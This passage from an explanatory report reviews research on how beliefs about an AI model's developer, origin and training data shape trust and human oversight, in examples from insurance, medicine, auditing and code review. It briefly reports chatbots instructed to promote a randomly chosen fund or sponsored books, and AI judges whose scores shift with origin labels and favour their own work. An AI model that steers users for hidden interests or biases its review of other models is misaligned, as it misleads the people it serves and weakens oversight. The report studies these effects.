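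The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as whether it came from the human nurse or one of the AIs. Accurate advice scored 3.46 for credibility when it fitted common sense and 3.12 when it went against it. The gap was wider for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. An overseer with the same tendency might send back a correct letter because its conclusion surprised her, regardless of who built the model.

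The experiment leaves open whether specialisation matters to people. ChatGPT is famous and the AI nurse was new, so ChatGPT's familiar name could have offset any benefit from describing the nurse as a specialist. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare a familiar and an unfamiliar product, each with a general-purpose and a specialist description.

The description may also have failed to change what people believed. Participants rated the AI nurse's competence at 4.82 out of 7 and ChatGPT's at 4.88, so on average they didn't think the specialist was more competent. Believing that a source suits a task can affect people's decisions, as Vodrahalli and colleagues found when they labelled advice as coming from an AI or from humans. An insurance employee who had seen a specialist model catch errors that a general one missed might respond very differently from someone who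 had only read the word "nurse".

People who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health tended to rate the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent than other people did, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to them because it seemed to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment. A specialist label may therefore raise some people's trust even if it hardly changes the average.

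### From good intentions to right answers

Someone who trusts a developer's motives may infer that its model's answers are right. That follows only if the developer was able to make the model do what it intended and the model had the information it needed for the particular answer. When a model gives a customer the wrong deadline in a letter, usually one of these conditions was not met, even though nobody at the developer wanted the customer to miss the deadline.

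How much a developer's good intentions should reassure users depends on what causes the model's errors. Suppose that 10 letters in 100 are wrong, nine because the model misread a file and one because the developer trained it to serve the developer's interests. If the employee learns that the developer means well, she should still expect nine wrong letters in every 100, so she has little reason to read less carefully.

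In the experiment with the two funds, almost all of the bad advice came from the chatbot's purpose. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model, GPT-5 mini, to identify the better fund without promoting either, it was right 99% of the time. When it was instructed to promote a fund chosen at random, its recommendation was right only about half the time. An investor who knew that the chatbot had no such instructions would have had an excellent reason to follow its advice. Good intentions are strong evidence that advice is correct when the model is highly competent at the task and somebody could profit from a wrong answer.

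Inferring that an answer is wrong because the motives behind it are selfish has the same weakness. The bank's chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time, because the bank's interest and the investor's sometimes coincided. An investor who always did the opposite of its recommendation would also have been right only about half the time, and would have done better without advice.

People don't always make these inferences. Those who read that GPT-3 was manipulative rated its advice about as effective as the "no motives" group did, while those who read that it was caring rated its advice higher. An appealing motive may therefore be more likely than a bad one to influence how people judge quality. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, and the word "trustworthy"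 made no significant difference to how they judged specific scenarios. These findings all concern opinions, and it isn't known whether an overseer who thinks well of a developer catches fewer errors.

A developer's own account of its motives is also weak evidence, because a dishonest developer would give much the same account. If 95% of well-meaning developers and 90% of the others say they care about users, someone who was 80% sure that a developer meant well should become only about 81% sure after reading such a statement. A statement against the developer's interest, such as an admission that it earns a commission, deserves more weight, because a developer with something to hide would be less likely to make it.

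Finally, the purpose that matters may be that of whoever writes the model's instructions, rather than the developer's. OpenAI built GPT-5 mini, but Greubel and colleagues wrote the instructions that made it promote a good fund to some people and a bad one to others. Salvi and colleagues used models from five developers, and all promoted the sponsored books about equally readily and effectively. The insurance employee would have to see the model's instructions to know whether her employer had told it to keep settlement offers low, because nothing OpenAI has published about its mission would tell her.

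## Beliefs about the training data

A well-meaning developer can still train its model on bad examples. If the insurance employee heard that her model had learned from thousands of letters with wrong deadlines, she would have good reason to check every deadline, no matter who built the model. According to Penn State, S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media there, thinks that much of the concern about trusting AI "should really be a concern about us trusting the training data".

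Users rarely see training data, so they depend on what someone tells or shows them. A developer can present its data as a reason to trust the model, or give users enough information to look for faults themselves. Most of the research concerns members of the public and simple systems that sort faces or people into categories. These systems are more like the one that gives the employee's colleague in the fraud department a risk score than like a model that writes letters.

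### Correct labels as a credential

Many systems that sort things learn from *labelled* data, which are examples to which people have attached the right answer. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, asked 430 people to try a website called Emotion Reader AI, which supposedly recognised facial expressions. Participants read that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 photographs of faces to train it. They then saw a sample of happy and sad faces with their labels. About half of the participants saw only correct labels. The rest saw a sample in which half of the labels were wrong. (The website contained no AI at all, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

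Chen and Sundar then measured *training data credibility*, which is how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable a person judges the training data to be. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had seen correct labels gave scores about 3.15 points higher than people who had seen labels that were wrong half the time. This is a very large difference, but the data also differed greatly. The only possible labels were happy and sad, so labels that were wrong half the time were no better than coin tosses, and no system could learn anything from them. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between a data set with 2% wrong labels and one with 10%.

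Next, two groups of participants saw the system read two white faces and two Black faces. It read all four correctly for one group and only the white faces correctly for the other. A third group saw no examples. Everyone then rated the system and their cognitive trust in it, which is close to functionality trust.

| Estimated cognitive trust, from 1 to 7 | Low training data credibility | Medium | High |
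|---|---|---|---|
| No examples of the system's work | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| All four faces read correctly | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Both Black faces misread | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Among people who had seen none of the system's work, those who found the training data highly credible trusted the system's competence 2.25 points more than those who didn't. The gap was 1.14 points after four correct readings and 0.13 after the errors on Black faces. Opinions of the data mattered less once people had seen the system perform. A track record should likewise reduce the influence of a belief about a model's country.

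Participants were right to take the two errors seriously, even though two may seem too few to override everything else. A system that reads 95% of Black faces correctly would misread both of two such faces only about once in 400 attempts. This calculation assumes that nobody picked the examples to make the system look bad, but in this case the researchers had.

The results for willingness to follow the system were different. Participants who had watched a video of someone else labelling faces found the data more credible when the labels were correct. That added credibility was linked to an increase in willingness of 2.32 points among those who had seen no examples of the system's readings, 1.78 points among those who had seen four correct readings, and 1.39 points among those who had seen it misread every Black face. So even when the data no longer improved people's opinion of the system's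 competence, they were still more willing to act on its readings. Chen and Sundar see this as a warning sign of over-reliance.

Participants reported this willingness by answering three questions and never had to act on a reading. The average answer across the whole experiment was 3.06 out of 7, so good labels may have made people less reluctant rather than eager. About 80% of participants were white and had just seen the system read white faces correctly. If they imagined it reading their own faces, they would not have been foolish to follow it, although they would have been wrong to recommend it for everyone.

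The questionnaire may also explain some of the contrast. Chen and Sundar started with 12 questions about competence and kept only the five negatively worded ones, because the positive and negative questions gave different patterns of answers. A person can agree that a system has flaws and still expect to use it.

Chen and Sundar expected people to find the data more credible if they had helped to label it. Some participants labelled three faces, while others watched someone else do it or saw a labelling tool they couldn't use. Helping with the labelling made no significant difference, perhaps because the quality of the labels was so obvious that nothing else could matter much. The researchers also meant to compare people who chose to label faces with people who had to. But 96% of those who were free to skip the task thought it was compulsory, and all of them did it.

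A sample of correct labels is weaker evidence of a data set's accuracy than it looks. If a developer draws 20 labels at random and all of them are right, up to about 14% of the labels in the whole data set could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If the developer chose which 20 to show, a user learns little about the rest.

### Other credentials

Developers can also tell users whom the data depict and who labelled them. Chen and Sundar tested the effect of this information on 597 people in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024). Participants expected a system to be fairer if they saw that the people in its training data, or the people who labelled the data, were racially diverse. Those who expected more fairness also tended to trust the system more. Chen and Sundar attribute this to a rule of thumb in which people judge a thing by how well it matches their idea of a typical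 case, so a system with diverse data looks fair.

A user who cares whether the system works for everyone should give more weight to the racial diversity of the people in the photographs than to that of the labellers. A diverse group of labellers might notice mistakes that a less diverse group would miss, but they could still be labelling photographs of only white people.

The researchers also invited some participants to give the system feedback. Those invited felt more in control, which was associated with greater willingness to follow the system. But when the system had shown no bias, white participants found it less usable if it asked for feedback, perhaps because they saw little need to correct it. If reassuring information about the data makes users less inclined to report problems, a company loses one way to find out that the data were worse than they looked.

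The promise of information can be enough to raise trust. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) gave 320 people descriptions of imaginary AI systems that helped to plan meals or set prison sentences. Some descriptions stated that information about the training data and the model's accuracy would be available, and others stated that it would not. No participant saw the information itself. On a four-point scale, the average trustworthiness rating was 2.4 when the information would be available and 2.0 when it would not.

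Some of this increase comes from the questionnaire. One of the four trustworthiness questions asked whether the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested, so a description that promised this information was bound to score better. But ratings of technical competence, which didn't include that question, rose just as much, from 2.2 to 2.6.

It is also unclear whether the promise raised trust or the refusal lowered it, because the study had no third group that read nothing about the subject. A statement that nobody will reveal where the data came from sounds suspicious, and one participant said it "makes me think they are hiding something". Either way, people responded to a developer's openness without knowing what the developer would reveal, as the participants in Singapore did when they graded companies on explanations they never saw.

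A more general description of a model can have the same effect. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, studied a system that gave feedback on practice job interviews. They described the model behind it as basic to some participants and as advanced to others. People who had read the advanced description agreed more with the system's output and were more willing to use it, so technical details can evidently impress people who have no means of judging them. Agreement with specific output is closer to reliance than a rating of trust is, although participants risked nothing by agreeing with a comment about an interview.

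### Warnings about the data

A general warning about doubtful training data may be too vague to have much effect, even if good data reassure people. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them had first read a warning that the sources of the chatbot's data were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

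The warning made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It did make the chatbot seem slightly less objective, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the researchers had decided in advance to disregard anything below 0.3. The data are compatible with a drop in perceived trustworthiness of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, so the warning may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were far more strongly related to their ratings than the warning was.

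Many participants didn't take in the warning. When asked at the end what they remembered about the data sources, 55% answered incorrectly. The warning had no significant effect among the other 230 or so participants either, but that group was too small to reveal a modest effect.

The warning also gave people little reason to think worse of this chatbot than of any other, since someone who assumes that all chatbots learn from whatever is on the internet already believes that their sources are uncertain. Chen and Sundar's participants, by contrast, could see smiling people labelled "sad". The German participants could also see the chatbot's answers, which were accurate and may have seemed sensible. In Chen and Sundar's experiment, too, opinions of the data mattered less to people who had seen the system get everything right.

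Another drawback of a more specific warning may be that people respond less to the fault when they encounter it. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, had 437 American adults read an essay and then use an imitation image generator to draw people in two occupations, such as surgeon and engineer. Some participants got only pictures of men. Among participants who felt that other people approved of using AI, getting only men lowered trust if the essay had been a general introduction to AI, but made no significant difference if it had warned them about gender bias in AI.

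That reaction would be reasonable if the warning had already lowered people's trust, because the pictures would then only have confirmed what they expected. If it hadn't, the warning served as an excuse made in advance. The essay was about bias in AI generally rather than training data, but a developer who admits that its data contain few female surgeons gives much the same warning. An insurer that told employees to expect mistakes in flood claims would want them to look for those mistakes, but employees might instead become less alarmed by them.

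### Skewed data that people miss

A system can learn the wrong thing from a data set with no wrong labels. Suppose it learns from photographs of 50 happy people, all white, and 50 sad people, all Black. Race and emotion are then *confounded*, meaning they vary together, so the data can't show which of them the labels refer to. A system that looked for a smile would get all 100 training examples right, and so would one that looked at skin colour. But if new photographs showed equal numbers of happy and sad people of each race, the second system would be right only half the time, because it would classify every happy Black person as sad and every sad white person as happy.

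The fraud department could have the same problem. If most of the fraudulent claims in its system's training data came from one city, the system might give honest customers in that city high risk scores, even if every claim was labeled correctly.

Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang ran three experiments with a total of 769 people to find out whether users notice such patterns, and published them as *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They again used an imitation system for reading facial expressions. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the happy faces in the first experiment were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second experiment left some racial groups out, for example by showing only white people in both categories. The third compared five sets of faces:

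- happy Black people and sad white people
- happy white people and sad Black people
- white people only
- Black people only
- faces with no link between race and emotion

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most participants noticed no bias in the training data. They began to notice it mainly when they saw the system misread Black faces while reading white faces correctly. Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face", and said that people often trust AI to be neutral when it isn't.

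Some participants may instead have noticed that all the sad people were Black and still answered that the system treated everyone equally, because they didn't know that a system can pick up such a pattern. Asking participants to describe the faces before asking about the system would show whether they had noticed the pattern. A chart would help people who had overlooked it, but people who had seen it and thought nothing of it would need an explanation of how systems learn.

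A wrong label is also easier to spot than a confound. In Chen and Sundar's earlier experiment, people rated the accuracy of the correct labels at 6.10 out of 7 and that of the half-wrong labels at 1.77, so hardly anyone can have missed the errors. One picture of a smiling person labelled "sad" can reveal a mistake. In a confounded data set, nothing is wrong with any single picture, so to notice the problem a viewer has to think of comparing the two categories by race.

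#### Who noticed

The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to perceive racial bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Race and emotion are just as confounded when all the happy people are Black and all the sad people are white, so Black participants don't seem to have been better at detecting confounds in general. They may have recognised an unflattering portrayal of their own group, which white participants had less reason to look for.

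This is a good argument for including people from the groups a system might harm when a company reviews its training data. The argument is less helpful for faults that don't portray anyone badly, such as a shortage of claims for hail damage.

#### Judging by results

Chen told Penn State that biased performance is "very, very persuasive" and that people who see it ignore the training data. This is mostly sensible, because a system's output is better evidence of what it does than a sample of its training data. But bias appears in a real system's results only after the system has treated some people wrongly. To notice it, an overseer must also see results for more than one group. If the insurer divides its fraud cases by region, an employee who handles only the city with inflated risk scores has nothing to compare them with.

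People who do notice an imbalance in the data may accept unequal results because of it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer. In one example, there was three times as much data for patients of "Race A" as for patients of "Race B". A model trained only on Race A patients was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B patients was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems. One was 88% accurate for everyone, another was 83% accurate for everyone, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

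When the two groups' figures were the same or missing, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the figures differed, they often thought keeping the gap was fairer. According to the abstract, this was especially likely when the gap matched an imbalance in the training data. According to the introduction, however, gaps seemed less acceptable when people blamed them on imbalanced data and more acceptable when they thought one group's cases were harder to diagnose. These statements are hard to reconcile. The participants were also unusual, since the researchers recruited them through a university's engineering department, student residences and online groups for data scientists.

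If the abstract is right, an overseer who learns that a system had little data on some customers may become more tolerant of its mistakes about them, even though knowing why the mistakes happen doesn't keep those customers from getting the wrong letters.

### Explaining the data to users

Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt, of the University of Manitoba, have studied for several years how to explain training data to ordinary users. In *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), they turned the documentation that specialists write for one another into short questions and answers about how the data were collected, whom the data described, what they were suitable for and what problems they had.

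An early version of the explanations also included who had created and paid for the data set. Anik and Bunt removed these details after testing the explanations on 17 people, who understood the details but didn't find them very useful. The group was small and most had a technical background, but the result suggests that users who can find out what is in the data may not care much about who made it.

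In the main study, 27 people read explanations for four imaginary systems. The systems for recommending bail decisions and recognising facial expressions had data with obvious faults, such as small samples and uneven numbers of men and women. The systems for university admissions and recognising speakers had fairly balanced data. On a scale from 6 to 42, the median trust score was 26.5 for the systems with faulty data and 31.0 for the others. Participants also considered the systems with balanced data fairer.

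The study confounds data quality with the type of system, because the same two systems always had the faulty data. Many people would distrust a program that makes bail recommendations however good its data were. No group read about the systems without the explanations, so the results don't show whether explaining the data raised or lowered trust overall. Participants' experience with machine learning made no significant difference, but with only eight to ten people at each level of experience, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

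In the interviews, 12 of the 27 participants said that the charts of who was in the data helped them see possible biases. For example, one participant noticed that most of the applicants in the admissions data came from Canada and expected the system to favour Canadians. An employee who noticed this could look more closely at decisions about foreign applicants.

Five participants trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed. Another pointed out that "being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". One person had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and lost confidence after learning that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, had helped. Their involvement isn't a good reason for doubt by itself, since people's judgements are often what such a system needs to learn from.

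One reason so many of these participants could see bias, when most people in the 2025 experiments could not, is that a bar chart shows the counts directly. Another is that a shortage of data about one group is a simpler fault than a confound, which ordinary charts can hide. In the example with 50 happy white people and 50 sad Black people, separate charts of race and emotion would each show an even split. Only a chart that combined the two would reveal the problem. A developer could truthfully describe this data set as racially balanced, which is the kind of information that raised people's trust in the 2024 experiment.

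#### Stories, questions and amount of detail

Asking people to criticise a system is a better test of an explanation than asking how much they trust it. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) had 39 people criticise an automated hiring system after learning about its training data. Some read the information in story form, while others chose from a list of questions and answers. The format affected the accuracy and emphasis of the criticisms.

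In a summary on his website, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), Anik reports that people who read the story made broader criticisms and connected several problems. Those who chose questions were more precise and felt more in control, but they looked into what they already suspected and missed problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

This makes a question-and-answer format risky for someone with a strong origin belief. An insurance employee who suspects a Chinese model of spreading propaganda might open the answer about political content, find nothing alarming and stop before learning that the training data contained very few letters with legal deadlines. She would at least have come across that fact in a story that everyone reads from beginning to end.

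The amount of detail also matters. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people either summaries or detailed explanations with the same core content. In some versions, users had to click to reveal more. The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but people preferred them. They also trusted the systems more, considered the systems fairer and felt they understood them better. Revealing the details step by step didn't reliably reduce the effort, but people felt they learned more that way. Anik and Bunt conclude that developers should embrace detail rather than minimise it.

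Anik and Bunt (2026) draw a more worrying lesson from the same results in their position paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They point out that people can feel they understand a system better when they don't, which psychologists call an *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, someone may feel sure of how a zip works until they have to draw one. Some participants also read only parts of the detailed explanations, possibly the parts that supported their first impressions.

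The higher trust scores are a reason to take this worry seriously. Both versions described the same data, so the longer one gave people no reason to think the data were better. Perhaps they took its length as a sign that the developer had little to hide. If so, a developer could gain trust by describing poor data at length, at least among readers who don't pay attention to the faults.

Anik and Bunt tried to measure real understanding by judging whether people's criticisms were accurate, but found this hard. Two people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts, and a person could name a plausible weakness without understanding much else about the system. The study therefore can't show whether felt and real understanding differed, or by how much. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions with consequences.

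In their position paper, Anik and Bunt recommend telling users what an explanation cannot establish. For example, a note could state that a description of the training data helps people judge what the system covers but doesn't show that any particular output is right. They also want each explanation to offer a next step, such as comparing results between groups, reporting a concern or passing a case to someone else. They haven't tested either proposal. The experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests one reason for caution, since people who read a warning may just get used to the problem.

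### From a fault in the data to an error in a letter

A description of the training data helps an overseer only if it changes which outputs she checks or how she checks them. Suppose the insurance employee has 100 letters to approve, of which nine contain errors. Five of the errors are in the 20 letters about flood damage, and the other four are spread evenly over the remaining 80. She has time to read 30 letters carefully, which catches 90% of the errors in them. She skims the rest, which catches 30%.

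| What she reads about the training data | What she does | Errors she catches on average, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads 30 letters carefully, chosen at random | 4.3 |
| It contained few letters about floods | Reads all 20 flood letters and 10 others carefully | 6.0 |
| Experts checked all of it | Relaxes and reads only 10 letters carefully, chosen at random | 3.2 |
| It contained few letters about hail, a gap the developer has since fixed | Reads 20 hail letters and 10 others carefully | 3.9 |

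The figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why the kind of information matters more than whether it is favourable. Learning about the shortage of flood letters lets the employee catch 40% more errors in the same time. She gets better at telling good letters from bad ones while her override threshold stays the same, so she has no reason to send back more good letters. Even if the statement about experts is true, it makes her oversight worse because it doesn't help her find the remaining errors.

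A warning about a fault that no longer exists also does some harm, because it directs her to the wrong letters. In this example, that harm is much smaller than the benefit of a correct warning, so the employee would benefit on average if more than about one in five warnings were correct.

The experiments by Chen and Sundar and by Anik and Bunt measured ratings, stated intentions and criticisms of a system as a whole, but not whether information about training data helps people catch wrong outputs. The nearest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which researchers showed people the training examples that had most influenced a language model's prediction. The examples didn't improve the decisions of people who already had the prediction and the model's confidence. This isn't surprising, because an influential example may help explain why a model gave an answer without showing whether the answer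 is correct.

Such examples may be more useful to the people who build the system. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) is about *training data attribution*, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. It reports interviews with six machine learning developers and a study in which 31 people worked through realistic scenarios. The research identified several tasks in which developers could use attribution. Unlike the insurance employee, who can only correct the letter in front of her, a developer who finds a bad example can remove it and retrain the model.

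The employee would find it harder to judge a large language model by its training data. She could look through a sample of the 10,000 faces that supposedly trained Emotion Reader AI, but she would learn almost nothing about how A.X K2 handles letters on burst pipes from a sample of its 8.2 trillion training tokens. From a summary of the kind that some laws now require, she may learn that a model was trained mainly on web pages, books and code. So were most of its competitors, so this gives her no more reason for doubt than the warning about unknown sources gave the participants in Germany.

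The date the training data end could be more useful to her than a long description of the data. If they end in January and the legal deadline for disputing a claim changed in March, the model may still use the old deadline. She should then check the deadline in every letter, even if the training data were all accurate when the developer collected them.

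## Oversight when reviewers know where an output came from

If the insurance employee knows that the model's training data ended before a deadline changed, she knows which line of each letter to check. If she knows only that the model is foreign, she has to guess what that means for her work. That guess can mislead her when she chooses which letters to read closely, judges whether they are right, and decides whether to override them.

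Experiments with doctors, auditors and programmers bear on these decisions, but most varied whether an AI or a person had supposedly produced something, or how much participants knew about a tool. Nobody seems to have given professional reviewers identical outputs under the names of different developers or countries and counted the errors they caught. The evidence on professionals below is therefore mostly indirect.

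### Choosing what to check

Suppose the insurer uses two models, and each gets 4% of its letters wrong. Reviewers have time to read 400 letters a month and catch 90% of the errors in the letters they read. Their manager distrusts one of the models because of its origin, so she gives them 320 of its letters and 80 of the other model's, picked at random.

| | Distrusted model | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|
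| Letters reviewed | 320 | 80 |
| Wrong letters among them, on average | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Errors found | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Errors found per 100 letters reviewed | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A monthly report listing only the errors found would show four times as many for the distrusted model. The manager would probably feel she had been right, although the models are equally good and the whole difference comes from where she told people to look.

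The mistake can also perpetuate itself. If she divides next month's reviews in proportion to the errors found this month, the distrusted model will again get 320 and the trusted model 80. She would think she was following the evidence, but it would never reveal her mistake.

While the two models' error rates are equal, the manager's choice does no direct harm, because reviewers would find about 14.4 errors however she divided the 400 letters. It does harm if the trusted model gets worse. If an update doubled that model's error rate to 8%, reviewers would find 5.8 errors in its 80 letters, half as many as in the distrusted model's 320. They would find 17.3 errors in total, compared with 21.6 if the manager had split the reviews evenly and 25.9 if 320 of the reviews had gone to the trusted model. The trusted model's error rate would have to reach 16% before reviewers found as many errors in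 its letters as in the distrusted model's.

There is little evidence of how often this happens. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed software reviewers about how they sort contributions they believe an AI wrote. The answers were self-reported, and some questions mentioned low-effort AI contributions, which may have encouraged reviewers to describe themselves as strict. Officials face the same problem when they decide whom to inspect. *Beyond Ads* (2021) notes that without a formal method, the US Environmental Protection Agency might choose at random or rely partly on investigators' intuition. If an investigator always visits the same kind of factory, most of the violations they find will be there.

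### Judging an output

The best measurements of how professionals read come from an eye-tracking experiment with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked them to review four files of human-written code. Labels attributed some passages to "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, and each passage had a label for some participants but not for others.

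Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. But their eyes jumped about the same distance between points whether or not a passage was labelled, which suggests that they didn't read more thoroughly. Some of the extra time may have had nothing to do with beliefs about AI. The label came with coloured highlighting and the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that instruction in their review. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the code but chose not to measure who found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

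Two other experiments with programmers measured results and reached different conclusions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The researchers found no clear effect of the label, although developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the other, in which 28 developers had to repair code. Those who knew that a machine had generated it searched and verified more, and made better repairs.

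The second experiment's small size may explain the difference, but so may the task. A developer who has to repair code must look for the fault anyway, and knowing that a machine wrote the code may help them decide where to start. Someone who only has to accept or reject a revision can do so without looking for faults, and the insurance employee's job is closer to this task.

General information about an AI tool seems to make little difference to doctors. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), 420 American physicians read a case in which an AI called MedAssist advised on a prescription or a referral. Giving some physicians more information about the tool had no significant effect on their confidence, how effective they thought the tool was, or the treatment decision they said they would make. In an earlier study by the same team, a slightly more detailed description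 had made patients more comfortable with such a tool. Professionals may therefore react less than the public to the kinds of description discussed in earlier sections, though the physicians were only answering questions about an imaginary patient.

Auditors do respond to whether a system is described as able to learn from new data. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* tested this in two experiments with accounting professionals. According to Gies College of Business' *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), auditors relied more on the learning system when the figure they had to estimate was hard to predict. This may be sensible, since the ability to learn is obviously relevant to the task, unlike a developer's nationality. But relying more on the system would be a mistake if it had learned from bad data.

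#### What radiologists say and what they choose

In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. Sixteen said the institution behind a tool influenced their trust in it, and they preferred universities and hospitals to private companies. Nine wanted to know which patients the training data came from.

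When radiologists had to choose between products, the provider seemed to matter much less. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022), 114 German radiologists made ten choices each, picking one of two hypothetical tools or neither. The tools differed in function, performance, time saved, price and provider. Every feature except the provider had a significant effect on their choices, and saving time mattered more than finding more abnormalities.

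The design of the German study helps reconcile these results. Its three providers were a maker of scanners, a supplier of radiology software and an AI start-up, so participants could not choose a university over a company. Each description also stated how good the tool was, and a radiologist who knows that a tool finds everything she would find has less need to infer its quality from its maker.

### Overriding an output

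*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the subject of origin beliefs. Thirty-two physicians chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, they first saw the results of a clinical trial that favoured red and chose a treatment. They chose again after seeing a model's predictions for that patient, and a third time after learning whether the model's training data had included similar patients and how well the model had performed on outside data.

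For one patient with kidney disease, the model predicted no benefit from red, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. They then learned that the model had not trained on any patients like this one. Their confidence fell markedly, but only three changed treatment again. For another such patient, nine physicians changed treatment at this stage, so the information sometimes had more influence. But if Hussain and colleagues had measured only confidence, they would have greatly overestimated the information's effect on treatment choices.

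Staying with the model may not have been a mistake, because the invented case had no correct answer and the trial had also excluded patients like this one, so neither source was a good guide. The physicians could not postpone the decision or ask for more tests. They also saw good performance figures on the same page as the warning about training data, and because of those figures one physician called the warning "a disclaimer and not a big deal." Most participants were still in training, so more experienced doctors might respond differently.

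A doctor's assumptions about training data can also make her afraid to override an AI's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied how clinicians used AI advice in time-critical emergencies. A surgical resident said she might be afraid to go against it "because I assume the AI was trained on the best standard". A senior surgeon distrusted the same kind of advice because he knew how his colleagues had trained but not how the system had learned. Neither of them had any information about the training data.

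Participants also worried that they might lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they ignored the AI. An employer therefore can't conclude from few overrides that the overseers believe the model, or from many that they don't. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of automatic alerts, often apparently because they were too busy.

Labeling advice as coming from an AI or a human has had mixed effects on professional decisions. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), who gave physicians chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI or a supposed radiologist. Some of the advice was wrong, and physicians at every level of expertise were prone to follow it. Hussain and colleagues note that physicians' ratings of the advice's trustworthiness varied with their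 training, but this may not have affected how much they relied on it. By contrast, *Man Versus Machine* (2022) reports that auditors proposed smaller changes to a client's estimate when the evidence against it came from an AI rather than a human specialist. Discounting good evidence because it came from an AI leaves the client's error in the accounts.

### When the reviewer is another AI

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, and experiments on these AI judges have tested the effect of origin labels more directly than any experiment on professionals. Researchers can show a model the same text thousands of times, changing only the name attached to it.

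Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics and then judge all of them. The university's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that the models agreed in over 90% of cases when they saw no source. When the researchers attributed a text to "a person from China", all four models agreed with it less, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose agreement fell by up to 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. These labels gave the nationality of a supposed human author, not of a model's developer. Most of the models also marked texts down slightly when they thought another AI had written them.

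The names of models can have large effects too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Claude chose its own blog posts as the best 47% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with correct labels, but only 18% of the time when its posts were labelled "Gemini". Changing the labels moved votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but moved ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. Asking a judge about specific qualities may therefore reduce the effect of labels. The experiment used only ten blog titles, so the exact figures could change a good deal with other texts.

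A label can change a judge's scores even if it doesn't name a well-known model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, told ten models that a selection of story ingredients was either "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The models scored identical selections 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale with the first label than with the second. Without labels, they showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness. When the same models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

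None of these tasks had a right answer, but some in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) did. Across 40 versions of various models, the models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher out of seven when the researchers attributed it to the model doing the rating. But in a separate comparison of 34 versions, the models corrected every wrong answer, whichever label it carried. A label can evidently change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. The errors in that comparison may have been too easy to show an effect, though, since a label can only lower the correction rate if the model has some doubt about the answer.

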